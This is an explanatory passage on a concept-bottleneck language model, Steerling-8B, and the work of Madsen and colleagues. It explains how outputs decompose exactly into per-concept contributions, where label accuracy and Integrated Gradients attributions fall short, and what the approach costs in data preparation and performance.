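The model multiplies each concept's direction by how active the concept is. The last step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of one contribution per concept and one from the remainder. If the score for "refuse" is 2.0, it might consist of 1.2 from a concept labelled "missed payments", 0.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. Removing the missed-payments term would lower the score by exactly 1.2, which matches its attributed contribution. A sparse autoencoder does not guarantee this match, because it is fitted to a finished model that does not use the autoencoder's latents in its computation.

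A concept's contribution can be calculated exactly even if its label is inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, so the label would leave out part of what the concept does. They therefore also require that the labels describe the concepts accurately and that the named parts account for most of the output. In a study of the concept library, people rated how well labels fitted characteristic words, giving the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. This shows that the labels make sense to people, but not that the model's concepts contain only what the labels describe.

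The guarantee is weaker for input features. Steerling-8B scores them with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The mask and the actual word both occur in training, but the mixtures of the two along the path between them never do, so validity holds only at the ends of the path. Agreement can also fail. For the refused applicant, Integrated Gradients normally gives 1/2 each to the missed payment and low income, although masking either one alone would not change the decision.

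Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer at many sizes, across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, but the reduction did not grow with scale, and the models' concepts matched their labels better as the models grew. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer makes up 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters.

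Preparing the data took far more work, because the team had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label a 1.5-trillion-token training set with them. Developers also have to commit to this approach before training starts, so it can't help explain models already in use. And the exact accounting begins only at the concept layer. An ordinary transformer still computes how active "missed payments" should be, so finding which sentence in an applicant's file activated it requires the same input attribution, with the same weaknesses, as for any other model.
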